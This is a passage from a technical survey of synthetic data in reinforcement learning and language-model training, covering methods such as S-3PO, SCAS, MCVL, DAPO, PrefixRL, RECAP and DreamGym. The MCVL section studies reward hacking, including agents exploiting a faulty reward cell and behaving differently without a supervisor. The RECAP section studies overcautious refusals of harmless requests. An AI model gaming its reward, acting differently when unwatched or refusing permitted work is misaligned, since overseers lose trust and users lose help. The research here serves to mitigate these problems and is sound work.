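Developers can also keep synthetic failures but use them only to train a second critic, which predicts costs. In the corridor, synthetic failures with a reward of −10 lowered the estimated value of stepping right from B from 0.9 to −0.19. If a developer instead gives these failures to the cost critic, with a cost of 10 each, the reward critic learns from real steps alone and keeps its estimate of 0.9. If one in ten of the cost critic's examples is synthetic, it estimates a cost of 1.

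The agent then maximizes reward among policies whose cost stays below a limit. With a limit of 0.5 it does not step right, and with a limit of 2 it goes to the goal. The developer can change the limit, or retrain the cost critic after finding a mistake, without damaging what the agent has learned about rewards. But if the danger isn't real and the limit is strict, the agent is as overcautious as it would be with a penalty.

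*Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li et al., 2023) applies this idea to mobile robots that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its method, S-3PO, trains the robot behind a safety filter, a program that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The filter prevents accidents, but it also keeps the robot from learning about them. The reward doesn't discourage the robot from proposing dangerous actions either, because it depends on the outcome of the corrected action.

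S-3PO calculates the state that the proposed action would have produced. Let φ be a safety index that is positive in dangerous states. The *imaginary cost* of a step is φ in the state the proposed action would have produced, minus φ in the state the corrected action produces. The first state is synthetic and affects only the cost.

The method limits the largest imaginary cost in an episode to zero. To train a critic for this maximum, it counts only the amount by which each cost exceeds the highest one so far. If the imaginary costs are 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the critic's cost signals are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5, the largest cost.

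Sun and colleagues prove that if a policy starts in a safe state and never incurs an imaginary cost with the filter on, it also stays safe with the filter off. The proof requires zero cost on every possible trajectory, not just on average. It also assumes deterministic dynamics and a model without errors. With a learned model, an error in a synthetic state could make a safe action look costly or hide a real danger.

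In simulation, S-3PO had no violations during training. When the researchers removed the filter for 10,000 steps after each round of training, the policies eventually had almost no violations and still earned competitive rewards. An agent trained behind the same filter without the imaginary cost kept relying on the filter. The researchers did not test an agent that subtracts the same imaginary cost from its reward, so the results support using the imaginary cost as a signal but do not show that storing it separately works better than a penalty.

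Separation also makes training more complicated:

- The cost critic must fit targets that fall in sudden steps over an episode. Sun and colleagues had to penalise predictions that rise where the target cannot, and heavier penalties reduced violations.
- Estimation errors can leave no policy update that meets the cost limit. S-3PO then lowers the cost first and protects the reward only later in training.

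### Teaching the agent to return

Synthetic states can also help to train the policy without entering the critic's data. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, use them to teach an offline agent how to recover when it leaves familiar territory. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution.) Their method, SCAS, works as follows:

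1. It trains a one-step dynamics model on the recorded transitions.
2. It takes a recorded step from s to s′ and adds random noise to s, which gives a nearby synthetic state ŝ.
3. The policy chooses an action in ŝ, and the model predicts where that action leads.
4. Training changes the policy so that the predicted state moves closer to the recorded s′.

The agent thus learns to get from ŝ back to a state the data cover. This requires no reward for ŝ and no label for whether the episode ends there. The critic trains only on the original data, but its targets use the action the policy would take in each recorded next state, so the changed policy still affects them.

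Some recorded states are bad places to return to, so SCAS weights each example by exp(α[V(s′) − V(s)]). In the corridor, with α = 5, a recorded step from B to C has a weight of exp(0.5), or 1.65, and a step from B back to A has exp(−0.45), or 0.64. The agent learns mainly to return towards C. With α = 0, both steps would have equal weight. Mao and colleagues found that SCAS needed a large α to perform well, although α = 10 was too large.

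The D4RL tests of SCAS used the same settings for every data set and five seeds for each. The table gives average scores for each robot and for a set of maze tasks. SDC is an earlier method that steers agents back to familiar states regardless of those states' value. TD3+BC keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, and IQL trains its critic only on actions that occur in the data.

| Tasks | SCAS | SDC | TD3+BC | IQL |
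|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (4 data sets) | 86.3 | 65.6 | 56.7 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah (4) | 48.6 | 45.4 | 48.7 | 47.9 |
| Walker2d (4) | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| AntMaze (6) | 68.5 | 48.2 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

SCAS's lead on the robots comes entirely from Hopper, where a robot that loses its balance soon falls. SCAS averages 67.5 over the 12 robot data sets, below the 77.3 that Sims and colleagues reported for RAVL, though RAVL's settings were tuned.

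Mao and colleagues also compared value estimates with actual returns over 1,000 episodes. SCAS's estimates stayed close to the returns. When they ran SDC without its separate penalty on unfamiliar actions, its estimates diverged early in training. In another test, they added random noise to the agent's actions for some steps of each episode. SCAS scored higher than TD3+BC, SDC and CQL, and lost less performance as the noise increased.

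The method only covers states near the data, because adding noise to recorded states does not produce distant ones. It can also train the policy to do something impossible. If ŝ is a robot already tipping over, there may be no single action that leads to s′, but training still pushes the policy to reach it. The weights also depend on V, so if V overestimates a state in the data, training favours returning to that state.

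### Testing a transition before admitting it

The last place to intervene is where transitions enter the replay buffer. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) present MCVL, a method that checks how learning from a new transition would change the agent. They designed it to mitigate *reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Their transitions come from the environment, and only the reward is misleading. The same test could in principle screen synthetic transitions, but they did not try this.

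MCVL first trains a reward model and a critic on data without any hacking. When a transition arrives whose reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, it proceeds as follows:

1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy sees the new transition in every batch, and the other never sees it.
2. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states.
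3. It scores each run with the agent's current reward model R and critic Q, which stay fixed during the test. The score is the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over n steps, plus γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ).
4. It admits the transition only if the copy that saw it scores at least as well.

In the game Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points whenever the agent presses it. The copy that trains on a transition with this reward learns to press the cell repeatedly, which moves the box down. The reward model was never trained on the 5-point reward and gives the new behaviour a low score, so MCVL discards the transition.

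Comparing the agent before and after a single update did not work reliably. One update hardly changes the policy, and by the time the policy does change, the critic and the reward model have already learned to assign high value to the hack. The test for Box Moving therefore trains each copy for 500 updates.

If the score is always within ε of a policy's true return, an admitted transition cannot make the copy that saw it worse than the other by more than 2ε. Likewise, MCVL never rejects a transition that would improve the true return by more than 2ε. With exact dynamics and enough runs, the error is at most

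(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the critic. Most of the gridworld tests used γ = 0.95 and n = 30. If ε_R were 0.05 and ε_Q were 2, the error could reach 1.2, and one admission could cost up to 2.4 points of return. The guarantee covers one transition at a time, so small losses might add up over many admissions.

### How far the admission test can be trusted

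Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten seeds each. The ordinary agents learned the hacks. The MCVL agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

A simpler method had much of the same success. The researchers froze the reward model after its initial training, admitted every transition and trained the agent on predicted rewards. This agent matched agents given the true reward on five of the seven tasks. It failed badly on Absent Supervisor, where MCVL succeeded. The remaining task, Tomato Watering, does not allow a fair comparison because MCVL used a special simulator for it, on which the hack did not work.

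The test depends heavily on the initial data. In Box Moving, MCVL without initial training did no better than the ordinary agent, while 300 training steps in a safe version of the game were enough for all ten seeds. In Absent Supervisor, increasing the number of supervisors on the screen from 1 to 10 made detection less consistent. The change was only visual, but it made the reward model's predictions inaccurate.

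This dependence is a serious limitation for synthetic failures. Suppose the agent's data show only safe walks through the corridor, and a designer adds a failure for stepping right from B. A copy of the agent that learns from the failure might pace between A and B and score 0, while a copy that doesn't would walk to the goal and score 0.81. MCVL would then reject the failure. That is the right decision if the failure is invented, but MCVL would also reject it if there were a real pit that the agent had never seen. Any method that judges new information by the agent's current values has this problem, because it cannot easily accept a warning that contradicts them.

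Opryshko and colleagues also tried keeping the suspect transitions and giving them a large negative reward, but this worked less well than discarding them. The penalties accumulated in the buffer and made the copies less likely to learn the hack, so the test could no longer detect the next hacking transition.

Computation is another obstacle. MCVL limited training time on the robots to 1.8 to 4.2 times that of ordinary training by testing only transitions with surprising rewards. Some gridworld tests used 5,000 updates per copy. At that rate, individually testing the 400 transitions MBPO simulates per real step would take 4 million updates, so a developer using a simulator would have to test whole batches.

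### Checks on the value estimates

A developer can use MCVL's comparison as an occasional check instead of a gate. The developer trains two copies of the agent for the same number of updates, one with the synthetic data and one without, then compares their value estimates on real episodes that neither has seen. Equal training matters because a copy can look better simply from having trained for longer, as sometimes happened when Opryshko and colleagues compared a newly trained copy with the current agent in an early version of MCVL. Using the same starting states and random seeds for both copies reduced the noise.

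The comparison of estimated and actual returns has to include actions the agent no longer takes. In the corridor with invented failures, the agent paces between A and B, expects 0 and receives 0, so its estimates look accurate. The mistake appears only in a held-out episode where another policy stepped right from B and got a return of 0.9, while the agent's estimate for that action is −0.19. An agent meant to learn the best policy has undervalued an action if its estimate is well below the average return another policy got after taking it.

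Such episodes are less useful for finding overestimates, because a better policy might really earn more than the recorded one. If the agent can act in the environment, the developer can run it from held-out states and compare its estimates with the returns. Otherwise, the developer can only make a crude check that no estimate exceeds the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. The exploding values in the experiments by Sims and colleagues far exceeded this limit.

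The developer should also compare the model's predicted rewards with the observed rewards in held-out transitions. This would reveal a reward collapse like the one Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found. The developer can also train with several shares of synthetic data to see whether the final policy gets worse as the share rises, as it did on the two standing tasks in that study.

The developer has to repeat the comparison as the policy changes and the simulator produces new states, because a successful check early in training does not rule out later divergence. In the humanoid runs by Hussing and colleagues, value estimates diverged at arbitrary times.

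## Synthetic starting points and assigned penalties in language-model training

When the agent is a language model, its state is text that includes the user's request, the model's reasoning so far and any output from tools such as a search engine or a command line. Each action adds one *token*, a word or part of a word, to the text.

When a language model only writes text, its next state doesn't have to be predicted. Once the model uses tools, part of the next state comes from outside it, and a simulated tool can get that part wrong.

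When PPO trains a language model, errors can spread through PPO's critic as they do in other agents. Many newer methods have no critic. They sample several answers to the same question and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. Because these methods don't bootstrap from value estimates, a hallucinated value cannot enter a target, but an assigned reward biases the comparison.

### How one penalty changes a whole group

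The best-known method of this kind is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the relative score of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

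Suppose a model gives four answers to a maths question, two right and two wrong. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets −1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the scores equal the rewards. Now suppose the second right answer hits the length limit just before stating its result, and the code assigns it a penalty.

| Answer | Score without the limit | Cut-off answer gets −1 | Cut-off answer gets −10 | Cut-off answer left out |
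|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 1 | 1.73 | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| 2, right but cut off | 1 | −0.58 | −1.70 | none |
| 3, wrong | −1 | −0.58 | 0.41 | −0.71 |
| 4, wrong | −1 | −0.58 | 0.41 | −0.71 |

The assigned −1 changes all four scores. Training now discourages the sound reasoning in answer 2 and discourages the wrong answers less. With −10, the wrong answers get positive scores, so training makes them more likely. Such a large penalty has little benefit because no score in a group of four can fall below −1.73. Near that limit, a larger penalty does little except shrink the difference between the scores of right and wrong answers.

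When all four answers are correct and graded as correct, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If one of them is wrongly given −1 for being too long, its score becomes −1.73 and the other three scores become 0.58, so the model learns to avoid a correct answer.

The false penalty affects the scores of only one group, and the next group of answers to the same question is scored separately. A critic would carry the error into its later estimates. But the update from the false penalty still changes weights that the model uses for every question.

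### Answers cut off at the length limit

Scoring truncated answers as failures was the default in the system that became DAPO. The researchers suspected that it confused the model about which reasoning was valid. They first tried *overlong filtering*, which masks the loss on truncated answers so that they cause no update of their own. Training became much more stable and accuracy rose. (If the assigned −1 still counts in the group's mean, it continues to distort the other scores, so a developer would have to remove it there as well.)

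They then added a graded penalty to the reward for correctness. The penalty is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and falls linearly to −1 at 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct answer that ends exactly at the 20,480-token limit gets 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

The graded penalty makes length part of the task, whereas filtering treats the limit as a truncation. A language model has its whole answer in its context, so it can in principle learn how close it is to the limit, unlike the hopping robot, which could not observe its remaining time.

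Using Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers added their changes to GRPO one after another and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Change added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | 36 |
| Looser limit on how fast unlikely tokens can become likelier | 38 |
| Graded length penalty | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token instead of every answer | 42 |
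| Dropping questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The two changes to length penalties account for 9 of the 20 points. Their separate effects are less certain because each gain may depend on the changes made before it.

Some of the changes also interact. When every token has equal weight, a truncated answer has the most influence in its group because it is the longest. If the truncated answer has 20,480 tokens and the other three have 5,000 each, it carries 58 per cent of the group's weight, compared with 25 per cent when all answers count equally. A false penalty on it therefore does more damage. The penalty can also turn a group of right answers into a mixed group, which the last change would then keep.

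### Starting from part of a correct solution

Dropping questions the model always gets wrong saves computation, but it also means the model learns nothing from the hardest ones. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, make such questions easier by giving the model the beginning of a correct solution. Their method, PrefixRL, works as follows:

1. It samples answers from the original model until it has one correct solution to each question.
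2. It cuts the solution at three random points, between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through, and adds each beginning, or *prefix*, to the question.
3. The model completes the solution, and a checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
4. Training masks the gradients on the prefix, so it changes only how the model continues. The original questions, without prefixes, stay in the training set.

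The starting point is synthetic, but the continuation and its reward are genuine, as in KataGo's games from hand-written positions.

Setlur and colleagues prove that any policy that is best on the mixture of questions is also best on the original questions alone. They assume that the prefixes come from correct solutions and that some policy the network can represent would produce all of those solutions. That policy can also finish any of the prefixes, so the two parts of the mixture do not conflict. The theorem covers only the final optimum, and the gradients during training still differ from those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

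They also construct a case where the number of samples ordinary training needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution, while the number PrefixRL needs grows only polynomially. The model first learns to finish the longest prefixes, then shorter ones, much as the reward moved back through the corridor one cell at a time. The proof is for a version of PrefixRL with a critic, and the experiments did not use a critic.

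The experiments used 1,000 questions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. The strongest alternative to PrefixRL first trained the model to imitate the correct solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with about half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. Its final accuracy on the training questions without prefixes was more than 45 percentage points higher with the Llama model and about 30 points higher with a Qwen model. On three sets of competition questions held out from training, the Llama model scored more than 10 points higher with PrefixRL than with the alternatives.

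Masking the prefix probably matters a lot. When Setlur and colleagues instead updated the policy directly on the stored solutions, with weights to correct for their low probability, the gradients were noisier and spiked at one point. Training the model to imitate the solutions before reinforcement learning left little variety in its answers, which made exploration harder.

Training a model with PrefixRL only on questions with prefixes also improved its answers to questions without them, though the improvement was slower when all the prefixes were very long. This transfer is a case of useful interference. The model did not simply copy its prefixes. On one question, more than half the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in nearly 90 per cent of its continuations. As training went on, it used the theorem less and adopted another approach that had been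 rare.

### Starting from flawed reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, instead start the model from bad reasoning. They had found that reasoning models tend to continue whatever line of thought they are given. When a 14-billion-parameter model had to continue from 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, its share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 68 to 48 per cent.

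RECAP inserts unsafe reasoning after harmful requests and needlessly cautious reasoning after harmless ones. The model earns a high reward only if it abandons that reasoning and gives a suitable response. As in PrefixRL, the loss covers only the tokens after the inserted prefix. RECAP does not label the flawed text itself as a failure, so the model can learn that it can recover from a bad start.

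The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths questions without prefixes. The table compares RECAP with ordinary DAPO training on the same questions. Each figure is the percentage of suitable responses or correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Test | 8B model, DAPO | 8B model, RECAP | 14B model, DAPO | 14B model, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
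| Harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, with flawed reasoning inserted | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Disguised harmful requests | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Harmless requests | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Maths (MATH500) | 82.2 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

The model improved most on tests with inserted reasoning, which closely resemble its training. But it also did much better on disguised requests with nothing inserted, so it had learned more than how to reject a particular kind of prefix.

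Peng and colleagues then varied the share, length and source of the prefixes. As the share of safety requests with a prefix rose, safety improved at first and then declined. When every safety request had one, the model did not learn to start safe reasoning by itself, although it was still safer than with DAPO alone. Prefixes of up to 500 words generally helped, but 700-word prefixes made the model less safe and less helpful than 500-word ones. The researchers settled on giving 500-word prefixes to half the safety requests.

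Training with safe prefixes made the model less safe than training without any, whereas correct prefixes helped in PrefixRL. Group scoring probably explains the difference. A safe prefix can make every response in the group safe, so all the relative scores are zero. PrefixRL's questions were so hard that the model still had work to do after the prefix. In both cases, a prefix is useful if some continuations succeed and others fail.

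PrefixRL's theorem does not cover RECAP, because RECAP's prefixes are deliberately wrong. Experiments, however, suggest that these prefixes do little harm to ordinary behaviour as long as enough training requests have no prefix.

### Environments simulated by a language model

A language model learning to use tools needs an environment that responds to its actions, but real websites and computers are slow to run in large numbers, and some actions on them cannot be undone. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, replace them with a second language model. Their system, DreamGym, takes the task, the history so far and the agent's latest action, reasons about what would happen, and writes the next observation. It also assigns the reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

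An invented reward can do more harm than an invented observation. Suppose four attempts to buy a shirt all choose the wrong size, but the simulator records one as a success. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The false success gets a relative score of 1.73, the highest possible in a group of four, and training then reinforces every step of that attempt.

Chen and colleagues bound the loss of real performance that the simulator's errors can cause by

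2ε_R/(1 − γ) + 4γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest possible reward, ε_R is the largest error in a reward and ε_P is the largest total variation distance between the real and simulated next states. They argue from this that a simulator needs accurate rewards and consistent transitions but does not have to reproduce the environment exactly. The bound gives this argument little support. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, misplacing 1 per cent of the probability of the next state allows a loss of 396, although no return can exceed 100. Describing the same web page in different words can also count as a different state, so ε_P may be large even if the simulation is useful.

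DreamGym's simulator writes out its reasoning before each prediction and draws on similar recorded experiences. Removing the reasoning led to more invented facts in the simulator's predictions, according to another language model that judged 100 trajectories. It also lowered the agents' success rate on an online-shopping task from 63.9 to 55.8 per cent. Removing the history of the attempt made the simulator's observations less consistent.

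Some simulators can return invented facts and still be useful for training. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool. The forecast for Seattle may be false, but the agent can still learn to choose the right tool, enter the right city and date, and report what the tool returned. How realistic the simulation must be depends on what the agent has to learn. An agent that has to learn how a particular program fails needs to see that program's real errors.

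### Keeping simulated tools consistent

Group scoring assumes that the attempts it compares faced the same environment. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) points out that a simulated tool may return different results for the same call in the same state. If a search finds the needed file in one attempt and nothing in another, the first attempt gets a higher score by luck. Random differences may average out over many groups, but a systematic bias toward certain calls would not. The method therefore keeps earlier calls and their results in the simulator's prompt so that the simulator can reuse them. This makes the results consistent, but it also means that the simulator repeats false results.

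*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) tries to keep its simulator from inventing details in the first place. The simulator can look up rules and examples from recordings of the real environment, the current state of the session, and everything the agent has already seen. Its instructions prohibit making up files, identifiers or values without support. If the real environment would reveal something the simulator cannot know, the simulator may write plausible content but must record its uncertainty. A developer could use that record to exclude doubtful steps from training, although a language model may not always detect when it is guessing.

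Other developers check trajectories after generating them. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) generates simulated examples of risky agent behaviour and uses a reviewer model to check whether each trajectory fits the task, contains the intended risk and is complete. If a trajectory fails any check, the system generates it again, up to a maximum number of attempts, and can use the reviewer's comments to revise the scenario. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes trajectories with inconsistent tool responses, impossible sequences of actions or safety labels that the events do not support.

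Both projects used the filtered trajectories to train guard models, which judge the actions of other agents, so the results don't show whether the same filters would improve an agent that takes actions itself. A reviewer can find contradictions within a trajectory, but it may accept a coherent simulation of something the real tool would never do, especially if it and the simulator are wrong about the tool in the same way.

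### Whether the gains carry over to real tools

Chen and colleagues tested their agents in the original environments: WebShop, a simulated shopping site; ALFWorld, a text-based household game; and WebArena, a set of working websites on the researchers' own servers. The table gives success rates for agents trained with GRPO.

| Agent and task | Original environment only, 80,000 steps | Simulator only | Simulator, then 5,000 steps in the original environment |
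|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, WebShop | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama 8B, ALFWorld | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 |
| Llama 8B, WebArena | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 |
| Qwen 7B, ALFWorld | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 7B, WebArena | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 |

Training only in the simulator worked about as well as training in the original environment on WebShop, but worse on ALFWorld. Adding brief training in the original environment gave the best result in five of the six rows. With PPO and a third, smaller agent included, this combination beat ordinary training in 9 of 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld and did slightly worse in the other three.

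The saving in real data is smaller than the table suggests. The simulator learned from 3,600 to 5,200 recorded trajectories per environment, often about ten steps each, so it had used tens of thousands of real steps before the agent took any.

The WebArena result is weaker. The paper's text gives a success rate above 30 per cent, but its results table shows only 9.1 to 14.5 per cent for agents trained entirely in the simulator. The test had 165 tasks, so the Llama agent's improvement from 6.1 to 9.1 per cent means it completed five more tasks. The comparison agents could run only four sessions at a time, and some of their attempts failed to execute or received wrong scores.

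Agents trained on simulated shopping did better on WebArena than agents that imitated recordings from WebArena, and the same held in the other direction. But performance dropped sharply when agents moved from web tasks to ALFWorld.

The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports stronger results with a simulator trained on more than 10 million recorded trajectories from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and phones. Developers can instruct it to produce rare conditions, such as a disk that fills up during a software installation or a search that returns only part of the answer. The team says agents trained in such simulations surpassed those trained only in real environments because the simulator can expose weaknesses that real environments seldom reveal. This fits the results from ReQueST, where unusual states helped most when ordinary experience did not cover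 the test.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists ways deployment differs from clean training environments: users make typos, the tool list includes irrelevant tools, calls time out, and tool descriptions may be misleading. An agent trained in a simulator that always returns a tidy response gets no practice with these problems.

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* cites ZeroSearch, an earlier search system whose agents did about as well with a simulated search engine of 7 billion parameters as with a real one, and better with a simulated one of 14 billion. *PhGPO* (2026) also reports gains, but it uses a simulator for both training and evaluation, so its results cannot show how the agent would perform with real tools.
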